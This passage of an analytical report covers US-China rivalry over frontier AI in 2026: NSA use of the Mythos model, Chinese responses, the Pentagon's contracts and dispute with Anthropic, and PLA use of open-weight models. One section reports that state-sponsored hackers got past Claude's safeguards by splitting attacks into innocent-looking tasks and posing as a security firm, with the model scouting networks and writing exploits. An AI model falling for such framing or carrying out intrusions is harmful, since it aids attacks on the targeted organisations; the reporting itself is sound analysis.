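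Around the same time, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An American official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that NSA testers had been checking the security of internal networks. A Chinese analyst following the press that month would have read that the NSA was using Mythos to attack other countries, that Mythos had broken into almost all of America's classified systems, and that the White House had taken the model away from the NSA. Nobody has publicly settled whether the first claim is true. The second was garbled, and the third was true only of parts of the agency.

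The best account of what the NSA was doing came in August, when current and former officials told the New York Times that the work was experimental. The agency was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This supports the claim that the NSA was preparing for offence, but it is not evidence of a break-in. One reason for choosing Anthropic was that the intelligence agencies were short of the newest Nvidia chips and Mythos could run on older ones, according to another New York Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The White House chief of staff personally approved the arrangement.

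On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean several things, including security testing. Under an executive order from June, the NSA's director decides which models have hacking skills advanced enough for special scrutiny, and developers may volunteer those models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The agency now helps assess the danger of the models it wants to use. A rival government cannot tell from outside whether the NSA is testing a given copy or using it.

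### What Beijing said and what 360 built

The Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 was already doing similar work in April, using AI to hunt for software flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026). Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, told the publication that AI was turning from an auxiliary tool into something like "a scalable engine for vulnerability research", even if 360 exaggerated some of its results. He also noted that Chinese law forces researchers to disclose the flaws they find to security agencies, which can use them for intrusions. American officials have their own review process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. Either government can therefore use a flaw found for defence to break into a foreign network.

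Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder, argued for a Chinese Mythos at a conference in Beijing on 24 June. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he called the American model a "cyber nuclear weapon" and complained that Project Glasswing had left China out. He said American organisations could use Mythos to scan Chinese systems for flaws, while Chinese defenders could not even look at it. He took the ban on Fable 5 as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly.

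Zhou presented two tools: Tu Long Feng, which searches for vulnerabilities and had flagged 3,432 by his count, and Yi Tian Zhen, which automates defence. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* notes that no outsider has tested either tool, and Zhou was selling security products to the audience he had just frightened. He did say openly that the best Chinese underlying models were 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones, and that 360 made up part of the difference with its own expertise and software. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 support his claim that there is a gap but do not confirm its size. Jie Tang, who founded the Chinese developer Z.ai, expected a Chinese model of Mythos's class before the first quarter of 2027.

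Zhou argued that nuclear war has never happened because both sides had the weapons, and that China needs a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability" in cyberspace. This is closer to Mutual Assured Destruction than to MAIM, because he wanted China to have its own Mythos, so that neither side would dare to use theirs, rather than to stop the Americans from having one. The nuclear comparison is weak because a software flaw, unlike a missile, becomes worthless if the enemy learns of it and repairs it. A government therefore can't reveal its best exploits without losing them, and every fix that Glasswing produces shrinks both countries' stocks.

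Chinese officials said less in public. In August Bloomberg reported that they saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and wondered why Anthropic denied China access even for normal purposes. At the end of that month Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and often used to signal official thinking, set conditions for AI talks with Washington. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the post demanded a clear line between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition", and insisted that the parties draw it jointly. This demand from the side that is behind comes close to stating the problem of toleration, though the post did not propose where the line should go.

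The most senior statement came in September from Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and spy chief. Writing in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and said that some countries could now find flaws in bulk and chain them into attacks on China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) observes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen also did not mention China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies. Mythos was one of several concerns for Chen, whose list of six AI risks began with political rumours and threats to the Party's ideology.

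### Whether a rival can tell defence from attack

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. What one state does to make itself safer often makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that its severity depends on whether a state's defensive weapons look different from its offensive ones, as a fortress looks different from a tank division, and on whether attacking is easier than defending. To test the second, he suggested asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Combining the two factors gives four situations.

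| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence looks like attack** | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states threaten each other | The dilemma remains, but states can protect themselves without alarming others much |
| **Defence looks different** | No dilemma, though aggression may pay; an attacker's build-up gives warning | Safest |

Mythos belongs in the top row. The model that repairs a browser can also break into it, and a foreign observer cannot infer the owner's intentions from its test scores. Who has access to the model is somewhat better evidence. If CISA had been the first agency to get Mythos, under published rules, Beijing would have had modest evidence that Washington put defence first. Instead, the White House let the NSA, which does both offence and defence, have it first and gave the defenders no instructions. It would be unfair to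 call this a deliberate signal, because the NSA does have military networks to protect and CISA was in some disarray, but a security dilemma can arise without anyone intending a threat.

It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. An Anthropic official quoted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) described attackers' advantage as a "long-standing trend" and hoped that Glasswing would help defenders keep pace. Working exploits for Windows at about $2,000 each suggest that Jervis's dollar still buys more in attack than in defence, since a large organisation spends far more than that on testing and installing an update. Yet Martin reported in September that vulnerability reports had reached record levels since June but nobody had observed a matching rise in cyberattacks. That is mildly encouraging about crime but provides little evidence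 about espionage, where a good operation leaves nothing to observe.

Whether AI helps defence more than attack may also depend on the country. Glasswing gave its members months to find and fix flaws with a tool that few attackers had. Chinese organisations received the published fixes but could not use Mythos to search their own private software, while the NSA could at least study how well the model would find flaws in it. While this lasted, American officials could reasonably think that AI was helping defence, and Chinese officials could reasonably think that it was helping attack.

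Jervis was mainly concerned with states that want to be safe and misread each other. Part of this quarrel involves no misreading, because the NSA and China's Ministry of State Security each have the job of stealing the other country's secrets. Better signals would not remove that conflict. At most, they could persuade each government that the other was spying and not preparing to shut down its power stations.

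### When breaking in is a defensive act

Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, took up that uncertainty in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). Getting into a well-guarded network can take months, so a government that wants to be able to attack during a crisis has to break in during peacetime. Governments also break into foreign networks to protect themselves, because the best way to learn what a rival's hackers are planning is often to watch them from inside their own machines. The NSA did this to a group of Chinese hackers who had been stealing from the Defense Department, and learned about their tools and future targets. But a victim that discovers an intruder sees only that the intruder has access, which could be used equally well for watching, stealing or sabotage, so it is prudent for the victim to assume the worst.

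Buchanan's argument closely fits the NSA's reported experiments. Looking for weaknesses in Chinese networks could equally be the first step towards attacking a port or towards spotting an attack on an American one. The technical work would be the same, and even the officials doing it might not yet have decided which purpose it was for.

Faster tools could ease one part of the dilemma. If a model can find a way into a rival's power grid within hours, a government has less need to break in years ahead to keep its options open. But the rival would also lose the warning it gets from discovering intruders early, and it might not believe that the government had stayed out. Speed probably makes the dilemma worse on balance, though there is little evidence yet.

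China had given the United States reason for the same suspicion before Mythos existed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it identified with high confidence as sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude then scouted the networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude hindered the operators by reporting passwords that did not work. An article by the Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's surprise at how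 quickly such abilities had come into use at scale.

The hackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by splitting the job into small, innocent-looking tasks. They also told the model it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company. This shows that a stated purpose is weak evidence when offensive and defensive work look the same. Claude was better placed to check the claim than a foreign government would be, because it could see every command.

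The campaign also weakens Beijing's complaint about exclusion. Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, as Deccan Chronicle notes, yet Chinese hackers have found ways to use its models. In its threat report for December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its ordinary models but, with one exception, found none involving Fable or the Mythos class. In one case summarised by Martin, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates in Hunan used Claude to run an "autonomous vulnerability research program" and found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the maintainers) in a major security product.

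Donald Trump has come close to admitting that this kind of activity is normal. When reporters asked him after a summit with Xi Jinping whether he had brought up cybersecurity, Trump said that Xi had talked about American attacks in China, and added, "what they do, we do too". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* treats the remark as a notable concession, given that American intelligence agencies call China the most active cyber threat to the United States. The remark also fairly described a practice that both governments were now handing over to AI.

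### Protest without sabotage

The public record contains no Chinese threat to sabotage Anthropic or OpenAI over Mythos, and no known act of sabotage. If MAIM already described how rivals behave, Mythos should have been a good occasion for either. *Superintelligence Strategy* singles out highly sophisticated cyberattack as one of three capabilities that need special care, and the NSA reportedly had a model capable of it.

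China threatened retaliation several times in 2026 over other issues. In July, Washington accused the developer Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, in this case Claude's. The Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). Both disputes were about trade and theft, and China's threats did not include a demand that anyone stop building or using Mythos.

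In August, Chinese officials were drafting a list of options that is the nearest thing to a threat against the labs. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the officials had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or other American developers, and would consider sanctions or a restricted-entity listing only if Washington first moved against Chinese companies. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* pointed out that Anthropic does no business in China, so such a penalty would hardly hurt it.

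There may have been espionage. Semafor reported, citing one person, that the June export controls stemmed partly from a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Telecomlive's *China access concerns could have triggered US restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos* repeats the claim, which nobody has confirmed. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. If these accounts are right, both were efforts to obtain or copy the technology. Espionage is the lowest rung of MAIM's escalation ladder, but its purpose there is to prepare for sabotage, whereas a company that learns from Claude's answers benefits from Claude continuing to run.

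Covert sabotage could have happened without anyone noticing or without the victim disclosing it. Beijing also had a temporary reason for restraint, because it wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. Still, the simplest reading is that China tolerated Mythos. Indifference can't be the reason, because China's spy chief named the model in print. Acceptance explains part of it, since China also hacks with AI and would not welcome a rule against doing so. Inability probably explains more. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for hacking, so Chinese intelligence had no cyberweapons project to spot and disrupt beforehand. By the time Beijing knew what the model could do, the NSA had a copy, and OpenAI matched much of its skill within weeks, so sabotaging Anthropic's next training run would not have removed those capabilities.

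Defenders of MAIM can reply that rivals should tolerate any project that does not design its own successors, and that Mythos did not. China's conduct fits that reply, but it fits equally well with the view that no deterrence regime exists. Either way, Chinese officials did not need to believe Mythos was defensive to leave it alone. They thought it could be a weapon, said so, and left it to companies like 360 to build a Chinese one.

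## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies

Anonymous sources revealed the NSA's work with Mythos, but much of the American military's work with frontier AI companies rests on ordinary contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would develop "agentic" tools, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks. The department did not name the missions, and its chief AI officer mentioned warfighting, intelligence and office systems together.

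All four companies also sell their models to businesses and the public. A rival that wanted to tolerate America's civilian AI and oppose only its military AI would find the two hard to separate, because the same companies supply both, often with much the same technology.

### What the companies agreed to do

The Intercept, an American news site, sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes the agreements' aim of building prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses include logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". AI tools based on these prototypes now run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

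Besides supplying software, the companies exchange information with the Pentagon. A clause in all four agreements lets the Pentagon give them test data based on military tasks and brief them on operations and threats, partly to inform how they develop and release their technology. In return, the companies tell the Pentagon how their best models perform and what they expect from future ones. They also agreed to run tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, and Google was to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI. The Pentagon hoped this would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

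Another clause has the companies forecast the risks of coming models so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise". This clause may matter more to a rival worried about intelligence recursion than the ones about fighting, because it gives the American military a contractual way to hear early if one of these companies comes close to it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies. Still, the Pentagon would probably learn more from even a self-serving forecast from inside a lab than Beijing could learn from outside.

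An amendment dated 27 February 2026 expanded OpenAI's involvement and covers its work on classified networks. Company engineers will work alongside government staff and "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American operations around the world. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because The Intercept is still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

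One version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. Commercial models decline some requests as harmful, and the Pentagon wanted as few refusals as possible. OpenAI replied that it had rejected the wording and that the released document was an early draft. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to some version of the same amendment. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is therefore uncertain what OpenAI signed, but by OpenAI's own account the department proposed the clause.

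### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic's models were more deeply embedded in classified military work than any other company's. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how that ended, and in it Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

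By January 2026 the usage policy for military customers was looser than the public one. It permitted analyzing foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for staff. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts.

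On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might obtain Claude without restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company.

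The formal designation followed on 3 March, under a power that lets the department exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might tamper with. Congress had written that power with foreign saboteurs in mind. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had made the case for the designation, emailed Amodei a draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". By April the NSA was using Mythos.

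Anthropic's Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous lethal warfare safely, and that surveillance law had not anticipated how much AI could do with information about Americans. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception, and he pictured such calls happening in the chain of command. He also warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation.

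The warning about interference was the weakest part of the government's case. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the department tests each new model before use. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. The objection to a veto is stronger, since an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so.

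Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave weight to the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Lin's finding about remote access only partly answers this concern, because a model that nobody can alter may still refuse an order because of its training. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic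 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

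### Where the work went

OpenAI reached its classified-network deal on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. According to DW, the department signed agreements for its classified networks in May with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. By September, Michael estimated that the transfer of classified work away from Anthropic was about 90% complete and expected it to finish that month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The work on Maven, the targeting and battlefield-analysis system built by the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the lead in AI changes so often.

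GenAI.mil also grew without Claude. It opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil joined on 31 August. More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use the portal, which handles sensitive but unclassified information. An official complained to Vincent that a task that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home takes four hours on government systems. ChatGPT Mil supports planning, policy and logistics, and one suggested use is filling in travel forms. Much of the portal's work is clerical, so a rival could easily tolerate this part of American military AI.

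The four original suppliers accepted different terms, as far as anyone outside can tell.

| Company | Known limits on military use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Excluded from Pentagon systems, with litigation pending |
| OpenAI | By its own account, no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, no high-stakes automated decisions | On classified networks and GenAI.mil |
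| Google | No oversight section in the papers released so far | On classified networks and GenAI.mil |
| xAI | No oversight section in the papers released so far | On classified networks and GenAI.mil |

OpenAI's limits sound at least as strict as the ones that got Anthropic expelled, and OpenAI says its signed agreement contains them. How they fit with an "any lawful use" clause depends on the exact wording. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety arrangements OpenAI had announced "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge that week. One of the companies in the May agreements said its contract required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

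These differences would look small to Beijing. The limits on surveillance protect Americans. Limits on autonomous weapons would matter to a foreign army, but even Anthropic, the most restrictive supplier, allowed the uses that most worried China about Mythos. Its policy, whose terms are the best documented, expressly permitted hacking and spying abroad.

### What an outside observer could see

If China decided to tolerate these companies' civilian work and oppose only their military work, it would first have to tell the two apart. A company can train one model, sell the public access to it, and adapt a copy for the Pentagon. It is not publicly known how much of Claude Gov or ChatGPT Mil comes directly from the commercial models, but training a separate frontier model from scratch would be very expensive. A foreign intelligence service might detect a large training run, but it could not tell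 from the run who would use the resulting model. Sabotaging the run would harm the civilian product along with the military one.

Data centres are easier to find. Satellite photographs of the buildings and their cooling equipment give some idea of how much computing goes on inside, but they don't show who is using the chips. Military and civilian use are partly separated, because classified systems run in specially approved facilities, and a rival that found one could treat it as military. But the models are trained earlier and can be trained outside those facilities. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in May, also run cloud services for hospitals and shops.

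Outsiders know military-tuned versions of AI models mainly as names in press releases. Tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves, for instance by making it refuse less. It needs far less computing than the original training, so it leaves little for satellites to detect. A Chinese analyst would need to query ChatGPT Mil on a closed network to learn what it will do that ordinary ChatGPT won't. Even then, the analyst would learn about only one version, which OpenAI could replace the following month.

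Cleared staff are easier to trace, because companies advertise jobs that require a security clearance and spies have long experience of following people. An observer might well discover that an OpenAI engineer had moved to a combatant command in the Pacific. It would be much harder to discover whether the engineer was repairing a supply database or helping to choose targets, and OpenAI's contract allows for a wide range of postings.

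Usage terms are the easiest of these features to observe, largely because of Anthropic's lawsuit, but probably the least reassuring. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce its military policy by technical means and could not see what the department typed into Claude. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic never receives the scores, and the scoring can't stop anything. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, and he did not know. If the company that wrote the terms can't tell whether its customer keeps them, a foreign government can't check through the company either.

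The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, warns that the military's use of AI is often hidden even from Congress and the public. It adds that the Pentagon itself may lack the data to monitor many systems properly because they are proprietary.

The US government can also change the contract terms. Hegseth's January memorandum set a new rule for every AI contract at once, and his threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a company might not be able to refuse in an emergency. A rival that relied on Anthropic's two prohibitions in December 2025 would, within a year, have seen the Pentagon replace the company that insisted on them.

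The dispute also gave Beijing some evidence that American AI companies are not simply arms of the state, since one lab refused its own military, took it to court and won one of the two cases. But the military kept its access to frontier models throughout by changing suppliers. The change also made sabotage a less useful way to deprive the Pentagon of such models, because an attacker would now have to disable several companies.

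### The minor-customer argument

A defender of the contracts could reply that the Pentagon is a small customer of an industry that remains civilian, and the figures seem to support this. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue. The agreement runs for two years, so the average is at most $100 million a year, or roughly 0.8%. The share is much smaller for a company the size of Google. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, gets more than 90% of its sales from governments.

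The reply is partly right. A company that earns nearly all its money from civilian customers has commercial reasons to build better models, and the contract papers describe neither a plan for American dominance nor intelligence recursion, the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja defend.

But $200 million understates the military business, because it is the ceiling of one early agreement and excludes the later classified-network deals. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) examined nine AI firms that had received recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned large stakes in companies that had. Together, they had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Defense Department work in the last fiscal year. That total includes firms much larger than OpenAI and covers more than frontier models, so it cannot replace the $200 million in the sum, but it suggests that the 2025 agreements were a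 small part of a larger business.

A more accurate total, even a low one, would not reassure China, because revenue measures what the Pentagon pays, not what it can do with the model. Civilian customers and investors have already covered most of the cost of developing the model, so for a few hundred million dollars the military can use technology that would have cost it many billions to develop alone.

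The Pentagon has a similar arrangement with airlines. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet programme, airlines that earn most of their money from ordinary passengers and freight commit aircraft to carry troops and supplies in an emergency. An enemy planning for war would care more about the number of aircraft than about the airlines' peacetime military income. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model can be copied, so the military can run its own copy without taking anything away from civilian customers.

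The military share of a company's revenue can also fall while the danger rises. If OpenAI's civilian sales doubled and its Pentagon income stayed the same, the military share would roughly halve. The company would have more money to spend on its next model, and the Pentagon could still ask for a version of it.

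## Open-weight models in Chinese and American defence work

A military can also get a capable AI model without signing a contract. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Researchers tied to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) started with an American model of this kind, and an American defence supplier adapted a later version of it. The best open-weight models now come from China, and the PLA has been choosing among them. A rival that wanted to stop this would have no supplier to pressure and could detect very little of the activity.

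### ChatBIT and Defense Llama

The Chinese model, ChatBIT, first appeared in a Chinese defence journal in mid-2024. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could answer questions about open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material. Two of the six researchers worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and the rest at civilian universities. The team thought general models made up too much information to be trusted with the job, so they fine-tuned (trained further) LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online.

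ChatBIT's developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, which university researchers had built from the same Meta model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both metrics measure how much a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, usually on a scale of 0 to 100, so these gains are modest and are weak evidence of whether the answers were true. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, calls ChatBIT powerful and relays an example in which it correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. Such a description is useful to a junior analyst, but it is also available on the laboratory's website.

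Few people outside China noticed the work until 1 November 2024, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether ChatBIT had entered service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning builds on what the original model has learned and normally needs far less data. But ChatBIT can't have learned many military secrets from a small set of records from the internet.

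Other Chinese researchers tried Llama on tasks closer to combat. Cheung describes a paper from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, that used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar and a second AI system to make moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised the score in a simulation by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

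Meta's licence prohibited military use and espionage, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it had little means of enforcing the licence. Meta had offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, and the files leaked online within about a week.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The same day, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would co-write *Superintelligence Strategy* a few months later. The company offered Defense Llama for planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses, but only inside controlled government systems. Scale AI's announcement gave no model size or test scores to compare with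 ChatBIT's. The Intercept showed weapons experts an advertisement in which the model recommended bombs for destroying a building, and they thought the advice was poor.

The Chinese researchers and the American company Scale AI did much the same thing with the same family of Meta models. Only Scale AI had Meta's permission, but this made no practical difference to either.

### What the Chinese military has asked for

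By 2025 the PLA no longer needed an American model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models. As the title of the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests, they were mostly worried about American companies such as Airbnb becoming dependent on them. They also examined Chinese military purchasing records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises.

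| Date of notice | What the military wanted | Models it named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, which staff could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen |
| May 2026 | Models for writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax |
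| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range that supports "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek |

A cyber range is a practice network where staff rehearse attacks and defence. The May notice only asked for comments, the step before asking for bids. The chairmen did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

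The chairmen also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, a unit thought to handle cyber espionage and signals intelligence, had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The equivalent American link is contractual, since OpenAI has agreed that its engineers can work in combatant commands.

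This is a political document written to promote its recommendations. It also rests partly on classified briefings (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), so outsiders can't check all of it. Independent researchers have found similar notices, though, and some of these researchers are more careful about what a notice proves.

In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and China's defence industry by late May 2025. The first dated from February, weeks after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous. Some references were to the same document, so the number of purchases is lower. Haver found only three likely cases of generative AI bought specifically for intelligence work, including a system to spot outbreaks of infectious disease. Another fifteen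 were plausible but too vague to confirm.

That October the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that dozens of PLA documents from the previous six months called for DeepSeek-based tools, and that defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces. Reuters itself saw a dozen tenders for DeepSeek-based tools but only one that mentioned Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Reuters could not verify all the documents Jamestown cited, according to the version of the story in the Taipei Times (2025).

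Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has the largest collection of PLA requests for proposals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of them from 2023 and 2024, covering everything from command to targeting. These requests show what the PLA wants but don't establish what it uses. A later CSET analysis, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, makes the stronger claim that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, but its evidence is still requests for proposals.

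There is less evidence of delivery, and it comes mainly from sellers. Haver found that TRS, a Chinese data company, listed the PLA's National Defense University and "multiple defense departments" among the customers for its DeepSeek-based intelligence model, but warns that such companies have a reason to exaggerate. Even so, parts of the PLA very likely run Chinese open-weight models for office work, medicine and the analysis of public information. The public evidence shows only that somebody wanted the cyber range and the command servers, though they may exist by now.

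### From a download to an isolated network

Adapting an open-weight model for a military takes four steps, and only the first needs the internet.
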